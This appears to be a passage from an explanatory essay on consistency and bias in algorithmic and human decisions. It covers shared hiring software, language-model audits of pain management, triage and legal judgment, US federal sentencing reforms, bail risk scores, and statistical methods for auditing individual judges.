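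Some of the excess, however, may reflect real differences between applicants, because two good recruiters who assess the same weak applicant should both say no. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern expected if firms decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had made the applications about equally appealing, which removed the main reason for independent recruiters to agree. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the excess came from the shared vendor.

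When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

The hiring data also had a gap that did not show in the totals, as in the example of the two judges with opposite leanings. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators usually become concerned when the ratio is below 0.80. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of positions had a ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants, by more than chance would explain. Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to those positions.

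Earlier work suggests that sharing data has similar effects. In tests on standard datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made models' outcomes more uniform, with larger effects for individuals than for groups. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from rival companies. On one set of photographs of faces, three systems for recognising emotions had error rates of 28%, 34% and 39%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 4% of the photographs, but all three were wrong on 15%. In a comparison of skin-disease diagnoses, dermatologists were even more likely than models to be right or wrong together. But the models' results, unlike the dermatologists', were more uniform for darker skin than for lighter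 skin. A second opinion from another model would therefore help patients with darker skin less than those with lighter skin.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared software needn't leave more people without work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether the firms use one program or 90. Even if two firms use the same ranking, the second-ranked candidate may be the next firm's first choice once the first firm has hired the top one. They accept that using one program changes who is left out, but see no general reason to expect it to exclude a particular social group more often. They also note that one program is easier to check for discrimination than 90.

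This is a strong reply about jobs, where rejecting one person usually leaves the job open for someone else. It doesn't apply well to diagnosis. If every hospital uses a program that misses the same woman's cancer, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

### The same patient under different labels

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, bring back some of the inconsistency that a fixed formula removes, because they may give different answers to the same text. An auditor who changes "white" to "Black" and sees a new answer therefore needs to know how often the answer would have changed even if the text had stayed the same.

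In November 2026, Young and Matthews published *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models received 56 written cases of patients in pain. Each case was presented with the patient as a man and as a woman of each of four races, identified either by a stated race and sex or by a name. A smaller test of four models measured how often decisions changed when the patient's identity changed and when nothing about the patient changed. Ministral-3 14B changed its decision about strong opioids in 18.8% of comparisons between a white man and a patient with a different stated identity, and in 17.1% of comparisons where the patient was the same.

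In the larger test, none of the 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another patient showed a difference after correction for the number of comparisons. A looser correction, applied separately to each model and outcome, left six differences, all towards higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients, whereas human clinicians have tended to undertreat Black patients' pain. The evidence of little or no disparity is strong for pain ratings, where no difference exceeded 0.17 points out of 10 on the 50 cases that a clinician had written. It is weaker for opioids, because the test couldn't rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points. Most of the models were small or older, so the strongest models of late 2026 might behave differently.

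The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same white male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. If two hospitals each chose a different one of these models, each would treat its own patients consistently but very differently from the other's, so treatment would vary with the hospital's software instead of with the doctor.

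Audits of emergency triage, which decides who sees a doctor first, have found larger effects. In an earlier audit of five models, cited by Young and Matthews, changing only the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on more than 9,000 pairs of cases that differed in gender. It found that a model could favour one gender even when its ratings were well calibrated to actual hospital admissions within each gender. An auditor who checked only calibration would have missed this, as with COMPAS.

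### A team of agents that agreed

Some developers now have several AI agents discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that they will correct one another. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in October 2026 with 120 real emergency cases. Each team had five agents running the same model, from one of five families: Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama. The agents first answered separately, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. The researchers tested each model family with four arrangements of who could read whose answers, which gave 20 kinds of team. Each team judged every patient in two separate runs, once labelled as Black and once as white.

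All 20 kinds of team gave Black patients more urgent triage on average, but the gaps were small, from 0.02 to 0.07 levels on a five-level scale. A gap of 0.05 is like moving one Black patient in 20 up a level. The agents showed the same tendency before any discussion. When the label changed a Qwen3 agent's first answer, for example, the Black patient got the more urgent rating 80 times and the white patient 25 times. Random inconsistency should go in both directions about equally often, so this looks like bias. The 20 results aren't independent, though, because they come from the same patients and only five model families.

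Discussion failed to remove the gap because no agent saw both versions of a patient. In one case, three of the five agents rated the Black patient one level more urgent than the white patient, while the other two gave both patients the same rating. After one round of discussion, all five rated the Black patient one level more urgent. In terms of the noise formula, discussion can reduce the scatter among agents, but it can't remove an error they share.

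Telling the final step to be fair made little difference. Removing every mention of race before that step also made little difference, because the agents' earlier triage ratings already contained the gap. Asking each agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team. The researchers checked 1,983 written explanations from cases where the two versions diverged, and none mentioned race, so a doctor who read them would have had no warning.

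Wang and colleagues recommend giving each agent in a team a different version of the patient, so that the comparison takes place within the team. This cut the gap between agents shown a Black patient and those shown a white one by 67% to 94% when all five agents could read one another's answers. Withholding the patient's race from every agent was simpler, and it removed the gap without making triage less accurate. Using different versions of the patient would be useful mainly where the models can infer race from other details.

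The researchers argue that giving Black patients more urgent care for reasons unrelated to need can make other patients wait, because emergency departments have limited staff. A hospital might consider such priority a fair correction for past neglect, and it could adopt that policy openly and defend it, but nobody had chosen the disparity in this case.

### Language models as judges

*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, is one of the few studies to test a language model on a case also given to sitting judges. It repeated with GPT-4o an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a fictional appeal by a war criminal. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the judges responded to sympathy and not to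 precedent. Whether this makes the model fairer depends on whether judges may consider a defendant's sympathetic qualities, which lawyers dispute.

Other studies have compared models with people who aren't judges. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026) asked both what is reasonable in difficult legal situations. The models' average answers were usually close to people's, but people disagreed with one another far more than the models did. Less disagreement would be welcome if each question had a correct answer. But if reasonable people disagree, a court that relied on one model would be adopting a single view for everybody. Waldron might accept this for the sake of equal treatment, while Marmor might regret the loss of an experiment.

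A model that gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated may still change its answer when someone rewords the question. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models what legal terms mean in ordinary English, and found that every model gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the same question. This could be worse than a judge's inconsistency from day to day, because a lawyer who knows about it can try different wordings in advance until one produces the answer they want.

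*LLMs on Trial* (July 2025) had models decide court cases while varying facts that shouldn't matter, such as the defendant's gender or the judge's characteristics. Across 15 models, the average inconsistency was over 15%, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Fourteen of the 15 showed significant bias. Where gender affected a model's sentences, women generally got lighter ones, the same pattern Starr found in American federal courts.

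Consistency is not enough if the reasoning is poor. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. Judges and members of the chamber marked the written rulings and found invented provisions of law and missing formalities. The models got 72% of the facts right but under 40% of the legal reasoning. Language models have improved quickly since then, so these scores are probably out of date. The examiners also wrote that one ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which is a more lasting problem for anyone who has to check a model's work.

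### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes many of these systems as high-risk, including programs that help judges interpret the law or apply it to a case, tools that help authorities assess the risk of reoffending, and software for triage in emergency care. AI in medical devices is also high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. The Act bans using AI to predict from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime.

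Makers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias and show that the systems are accurate and robust. Singh and Castillo read this requirement as including resilience to inconsistencies, so disagreement between equally good models could become a legal problem as well as a moral one. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as courts and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

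## Reforms, trials and the auditing of individuals

Institutions have tried to make judges and doctors more consistent by giving them binding rules, risk scores and feedback on their own decisions. These reforms have often reduced the differences they targeted, at least for a while. Their effects on gaps between groups have been much less predictable, and some reforms have given more power to people whose decisions are harder to audit.

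### The federal guidelines and *Booker*

From 1987, US federal judges had to place each offender on a grid of 258 cells based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. Each cell had a range of sentences, with the maximum usually no more than 25% above the minimum. Judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons, and the losing side could appeal.

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges in 26 courthouses that assigned cases at random. Their averages count acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero:

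| | 1986–87 | 1988–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 29 months | 35 months |
| Expected difference between two judges' averages | 17% | 11% |
| The same difference in months | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The difference fell by about a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer. Hofer and colleagues also found an improvement, using a different measure. According to figures that Anderson and colleagues quote, the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.08% ten years later. Those percentages are small partly because crimes vary so much. They also reflect only differences in judges' average severity, which Hofer and colleagues call the "tip of the iceberg" of disagreement between judges. Some types of case showed no improvement, and regional differences in drug-trafficking sentences seem to have grown.

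The guidelines may not be responsible for all of the improvement. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 didn't fall under the guidelines. The reform also abolished parole. Before 1987, parole officials had used their own guidelines to decide when to release prisoners, so the time prisoners served may have varied less than their sentences did.

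In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and two decisions in December 2007 gave judges more freedom still. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers 413 judges in 30 cities and remains the Commission's most recent report on judges in the same courthouse. For each case, the Commission calculated how far the sentence was from the bottom of the guideline range. A sentence of 39 months where the range began at 63, for example, counts as −38%. It then averaged these percentages for each judge and compared the judges within each city:

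| | 2005–07 | 2007–11 | 2011–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between a city's strictest and most lenient judges | 18.2 points | 23.7 points | 27.6 points |
| Standard deviation among a city's judges | 5.8 points | 7.7 points | 8.3 points |

If the guideline range starts at 60 months, a gap of 27.6 percentage points is nearly 17 months in prison. The gap between the two most extreme judges tends to grow as a court gets more judges, but the standard deviation, which measures the spread among all of them, also rose by more than 40%. Neither figure is adjusted for chance, and judges with as few as 50 sentences were included. The Commission also excluded about half of all cases, including those where a mandatory minimum left the judge little choice.

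Oklahoma City went against the trend, with its gap shrinking from 32.1 points to 6.9, while Philadelphia's reached 63.8. The U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded that in most cities a defendant's sentence "increasingly depends on which judge" gets the case. The law professor Nora Demleitner told Law360 that this conclusion was "melodramatic" because it focused on uniformity and paid little attention to sentence length.

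In Chicago in the last period, the strictest judge gave sentences about 4% above the guideline minimum on average, and the most lenient gave sentences about 45% below it, or roughly 63 months against 33 for a 60-month minimum. The strictest judge was sentencing roughly as the old binding guidelines had required every judge to, and the gap had opened mainly because other judges had become more lenient. On Gans's view, a defendant before the strictest judge has a complaint only if 63 months is too long, while on Waldron's the defendant may have one even if it is not, because the state is applying two scales of punishment at once.

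### One rule for crack and another for powder

A rule that every judge applies identically can still widen the gap between groups. Under the 1986 drug law, 5 grams of crack cocaine brought the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine, and most federal defendants in crack cases were Black.

Suppose 100 dealers from group X and 100 from group Y each sell 50 grams of cocaine. Eighty of the dealers from X sell crack, compared with 20 from Y. Every judge gives ten years for the crack and two for the powder:

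group X: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 years

group Y: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 years

An auditor will find no difference between judges, and none between the groups after adjusting for the type of drug. The 4.8-year gap comes entirely from the rule. Hofer and colleagues therefore argue that the important question about racial fairness in federal sentencing is which factors should be legally relevant. They say the gap between Black and white defendants' average sentences grew after the guidelines took effect, largely because more Black defendants faced the heavy penalties for trafficking drugs, especially crack.

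Whether such a gap is unfair depends on whether crack is so much worse than powder. The Sentencing Commission studied this and found no sufficient reason for the ratio. In 1995 it proposed treating equal amounts of the two drugs equally, but Congress refused. Bjerk (2017) reports in *Mandatory Minimum Policy Reform and the Sentencing of Crack Cocaine Defendants* that reform later had support from both parties. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 cut the ratio to about 18 to 1.

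Uniform rules can also treat unlike cases alike. A courier paid a few hundred dollars and the owner of the drugs may face the same minimum sentence because they handled the same weight. *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the guidelines, which assigned numbers to almost every feature of the crime but for years told judges to disregard most offenders' backgrounds, including traumatic childhoods and untreated mental illness. The Commission removed that advice in 2025. Judges may now give an offender's background more weight, but they have no guidance on how much, so their sentences may well differ more.

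### Discretion moves to the prosecutor

When a rule ties the sentence to particular facts, whoever establishes those facts gains power. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an undercover agent who decides how much of a drug to buy from a suspect, and so helps to determine the sentence. Prosecutors gained more power, because under the guidelines a judge could give a defendant a shorter sentence for helping the authorities only if the prosecutor asked. In 1994, judges made such reductions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. Differences between the cases may explain some of that gap, but prosecutors' offices also had very different policies about when to ask.

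The 2010 reform accidentally created a good test of how prosecutors use this power. It raised the threshold for a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 grams of crack to 280. Before then, 280 grams had no special significance, so cases didn't cluster there. Tuttle (2019) found that the share of cases at or just above 280 grams rose after the change, and rose much more for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. Differences in criminal history or in the amount of crack police had seized couldn't explain this. Tuttle traced the extra cases to about 20–30% of prosecutors, and found that the share of cases at or just above 280 grams fell in 2013, when courts began to require stronger proof of the amount.

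A study published in autumn 2026 suggests how prosecutors use conspiracy charges to trigger mandatory minimum sentences. *Mandatory Minimum Sentencing Oftentimes Means 10 More Months in Prison, Study Finds* (Phillips, 2026) describes the study, in which the economist Spencer Cooper examined all federal drug-trafficking cases from 2010 to 2021. A conspiracy charge lets prosecutors count drugs that other people handled. If someone is caught with 499 grams of powder cocaine, one more gram from an associate is enough to reach the threshold for a five-year minimum. Cooper found that prosecutors used conspiracy charges in this way more often against Black and Hispanic defendants. Mandatory minimums added about ten months to defendants' sentences, mostly through plea bargaining.

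Ten months is much more than the 3.9-month difference between two typical judges' average sentences after the guidelines. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is the effect of a minimum on defendants and the second is based on judges' whole caseloads. Still, they suggest that reformers who look only at differences between judges may miss a larger problem.

The effect also varies by drug. Bjerk (2017), in *Mandatory Minimums and the Sentencing of Federal Drug Crimes*, found that eligibility for a minimum made no difference to the average crack sentence, because crack sentences were generally long enough already. Telling prosecutors to show restraint may not be enough. In August 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder instructed them to stop charging mandatory minimums against certain low-level drug offenders, but Didwania (2020), in *(How Much) Do Mandatory Minimums Matter*,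 concluded that the policy did not work as intended.

### Giving judges a risk score

A risk score gives every judge the same prediction about a defendant but leaves the decision to the judge. In 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason.

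Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their bail decisions sharply at first, but that releases increased only a little. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes rose slightly. After allowing for trends that differed across the state, Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in detention.

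The economist Alex Albright studied judges' initial bail decisions in the same state, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), and found that the racial gap grew. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with more white defendants also changed their behaviour more. This second effect can open a gap even if no judge considers race. Suppose two counties each release half of all defendants, and then judges in the first raise their rate to 70% while judges in the second ignore the reform. If 80% of white defendants but only 20% of Black defendants live in the first county, the statewide rates become:

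white defendants: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Black defendants: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

Stevenson's and Albright's results are compatible, because the first bail decision doesn't settle whether a defendant stays in jail. But neither study had a randomly chosen comparison group.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. One judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases (Raji and Liu, 2025, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*). Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It also had little effect on racial differences, though it may have widened the gap between men and women. In a 2025 reanalysis, Eli Ben-Michael and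 colleagues, including Imai, found no improvement in how well the judge reserved cash bail for people who would otherwise have misbehaved. They also found that the score's own recommendations would have done worse than the judge.

A larger trial in four Utah counties had a clearer effect on decisions. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe judges who decided from paper files, with or without the same score. The table shows shares of all cases:

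| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score favoured release, and the judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Score favoured release, but the judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |

When the score favoured release, judges who could see it released about 28% of defendants, compared with about 20% for judges who couldn't. Showing judges the score therefore increased releases, but they still rejected most of its recommendations to release.

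These trials may understate what a score would do if judges had it in every case. Raji and Liu point out that someone who sees a score in only half of their cases may ignore it throughout, to treat all cases consistently. A judge who often sees the score turn out to be wrong may also stop trusting it. To measure such effects, researchers could vary how often different judges see the score, as well as which defendants have one. The Dane County trial couldn't have done this because it had only one judge.

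### Showing clinicians what their colleagues think

The experiment by Centola and colleagues, in which 840 clinicians watched a video of either a white man or a Black woman describing the same chest pain, also tested a remedy. Some clinicians reconsidered their answers alone. Others could see the average estimate of an anonymous group of colleagues who had watched the same video before revising their own. Those who worked alone showed no significant reduction in bias. Those who saw their colleagues' estimates became more accurate, and their final recommendations no longer differed between the two patients. More of them also chose the treatment in the medical guidelines, so they presumably agreed with one another more.

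This result is better than the one Wang and colleagues got from teams of AI agents, whose discussions preserved the racial gap. One possible reason is that some clinicians had the right answer from the start and kept it, while less accurate colleagues changed theirs. Colleagues' estimates wouldn't correct an error that everyone shared, just as discussion didn't correct the error the agents shared. The clinicians were judging a video, so the experiment doesn't show how long the improvement would last in a hospital.

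Feedback has improved doctors' behaviour in clinics, at least on average. In a trial that Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, some American primary-care doctors received regular emails telling them whether they were among the best performers at avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. Their rate of inappropriate prescriptions fell from 19.9% to 3.7%, compared with a fall from 24.1% to 13.1% among doctors who got no such feedback. The trial didn't test whether the improvement was equal for different groups of patients. Comparing doctors with the best performers makes sense for antibiotics because there is good evidence about who needs them. There is no similar list of best performers for sentencing, so feedback could only show judges what other judges do.

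Conferring with colleagues does not guarantee agreement either. In one New York federal court, judges discussed each case with two colleagues before sentencing. When Partridge and Eldridge sent out their identical files, judges with experience of this system agreed with their peers no more than other judges did.

### What fifty cases can show about one judge

Any feedback that names a judge or doctor needs to separate that person's habits from luck. Suppose every judge in a state has exactly the same tendency to release half of all defendants, and each hears 50 comparable cases. Their recorded rates will still differ by chance. The standard error of each rate is:

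√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points

About 95% of the judges will have rates within two standard errors of the average, between 36% and 64%. The other 5% will fall outside that range by chance. In a court with 20 such judges, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look unusual (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Anderson and colleagues measured how much chance contributes to differences between judges' average sentences. In 1986–87 the raw averages of two judges in the same courthouse differed by about 31%. When the researchers randomly reassigned the same sentences among the judges, which removed any real differences, the averages still differed by about 24%. Their estimate of 17% for the real difference comes from a model that allows for this chance variation.

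A funnel plot makes the same allowance for individuals. Each judge is a dot, with the number of cases along the bottom and the release rate up the side. Curved lines show how far a rate could plausibly stray by chance, and they draw closer together as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its shape. With an average rate of 50%, the lines are at these levels:

| Cases | Two standard errors | Three standard errors |
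|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 29% to 71% |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 39% to 61% |
| 800 | 46% to 54% | 45% to 55% |

A judge who releases 60% is unremarkable with 50 cases but well outside the lines with 800. Auditors who compare hundreds of people often use the outer lines, which only about 3 in 1,000 identical judges would cross, but they then miss more judges who really are unusual. With very large caseloads, a difference of one or two points may be clearly real but too small to matter.

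Shrinkage gives a best guess about each judge by pulling the recorded rate towards the average, and pulling hardest when there are few cases:

best guess = average + w × (recorded rate − average)

w = (real spread)² / ((real spread)² + (standard error)²)

Suppose the judges' real tendencies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and one judge has released 70% of defendants. With 50 cases, w is 25/(25 + 50), or one-third, so the best guess at that judge's true rate is 57%. With 800 cases, w is 0.89 and the best guess is 68%. Shrinkage protects judges from hasty conclusions, but it also makes a truly extreme judge with few cases look ordinary, which does nothing to protect that judge's defendants.

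Auditing one judge for a gap between groups takes even more cases. If a judge hears 50 defendants from each of two groups, the standard error of the gap is √(7.1² + 7.1²), or 10 points. A two-standard-error test would miss even a true gap of 20 points about half the time.

### Finding the right colleagues to compare

All these calculations assume comparable cases. When a court doesn't assign cases at random, an auditor can build a peer benchmark, which estimates what a judge's colleagues would have done with that judge's kind of caseload. Suppose a judge hears 80 robberies and 20 thefts and jails 65 of the 100 offenders. Colleagues jail 70% of robbers and 20% of thieves, but most of their cases are thefts, so they jail only 30% overall. The judge looks more than twice as harsh. The benchmark gives colleagues' decisions the judge's own mix of cases:

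0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

The judge is only five points above it.

In *Judges on the Benchmark*, Nguyen and Ridgeway compared each of 424 Pennsylvania judges with colleagues who had similar cases, using detailed facts from more than 760,000 cases. If a judge had one third-degree robbery by an offender with a certain record, and colleagues had two just like it, each of those two counted as half a case. If no colleague had a similar case, the researchers dropped the judge's case. They did not match cases on the offender's race, because doing so could excuse a judge for sentencing one race more harshly. They also did not match on whether the offender had gone to trial, since a judge shouldn't punish people for using that right.

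The judges most inclined to use jail or prison did so 22 percentage points more often than their benchmarks. Nguyen and Ridgeway calculated that if the top fifth of judges halved their excess use of incarceration, the state's incarceration rate would fall by two percentage points. They also left out the county so that they could compare judges across the state. This lets an auditor notice when a whole courthouse is harsh, but a judge may then be blamed for local prosecutors' habits. Because the benchmark comes from other judges' decisions, a judge who is lenient for good reasons will look as unusual as one who is careless.

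### Review or punishment?

How sure an auditor needs to be depends on what happens to the people the audit flags. In a hypothetical group of 400 judges with 50 comparable cases each, the true release rate is 50% for 380 judges and 70% for the other 20. An auditor who flags everyone outside the range from 36% to 64% will catch about 16 of the 20. But about 19 of the 380 ordinary judges will also fall outside that range by chance, so more than half of the flagged judges will have a true release rate of 50%.

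Those mistakes take up a few afternoons if a flag only leads a senior judge to read some of the files, but if it leads to a lost promotion, 19 people will be punished for bad luck. Waiting for a second, separate set of 50 cases prevents most of these mistakes. An ordinary judge has only about a 1 in 800 chance of falling outside the range on the same side twice, so on average fewer than one of the 380 would be flagged both times, compared with about 13 of the 20 unusual judges. Even then, somebody should read the files and hear the judge's explanation before imposing any penalty, because the records may omit whatever made the cases different.

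Penalties also give people a reason to change their rates instead of their judgement. A radiologist who must match her colleagues' diagnosis rate may miss more pneumonia, and a judge could match a benchmark by detaining a few more people without choosing them carefully.

People can dismiss a review of their decisions. Plesničar, in *The challenges of being imperfect*, studied how Slovenian judges and prosecutors, who have no formal sentencing guidelines, reacted to evidence of their inconsistency. Some rationalised their decisions. Others asked colleagues for advice or relied on personal "sentencing codes", which may make a judge more consistent without bringing their decisions closer to those of other judges. A private report will therefore probably work better if someone follows it up.

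### Should the public know which judge it is?

The U.S. Sentencing Commission identifies judges only by number, but TRAC, an American research centre that obtains government records, names them. Its *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* accompanied reports on individual judges, which compare each judge's prison sentences with those of every colleague in the courthouse and show whether their caseloads were alike. TRAC has published such reports on 873 judges.

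Auditing individual judges could be a crime in France. Article 33 of a justice reform law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse judges' identities to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties that include up to five years in prison. The law was passed when France planned to put all court decisions online, and after a French lawyer had published statistics showing large differences between named judges in immigration cases. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to choose their courts, and that either could distort the working of justice.

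The argument from independence is strongest where a bad ranking can damage a judge's career. A judge who knows that a newspaper will print her release rate may detain a defendant she would otherwise have freed. Publicity also makes statistical mistakes more harmful, since few readers will check whether a judge's rate is based on 50 cases or 800. American federal judges have jobs for life and can ignore a bad ranking more easily than judges who need promotion or re-election.

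Supporters of publication answer that judges exercise the state's power over people who can't choose who will judge them, and that the public is entitled to know how they use it. The Chicago lawyers in Waldron's account knew which of 28 judges to avoid without any published statistics. A ban preserves experienced lawyers' advantage over a defendant facing court for the first time. It also stops outsiders from discovering biased judges whom the courts have chosen to overlook. Random assignment of cases largely prevents litigants from picking their courts, without restricting what anyone may publish.

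The French ban seems too broad, because it covers careful benchmarks as well as misleading league tables. The worry about pressure on judges is reasonable, but courts could address much of it in other ways. They could send each judge a private benchmark, publish the spread among unnamed judges, and let independent researchers check the underlying records. They could then name a judge when a large difference has persisted for several years and remains unexplained after a review of the files. Courts would still decide what counts as an explanation, so this would satisfy critics only if someone outside the courts could check the reviews.
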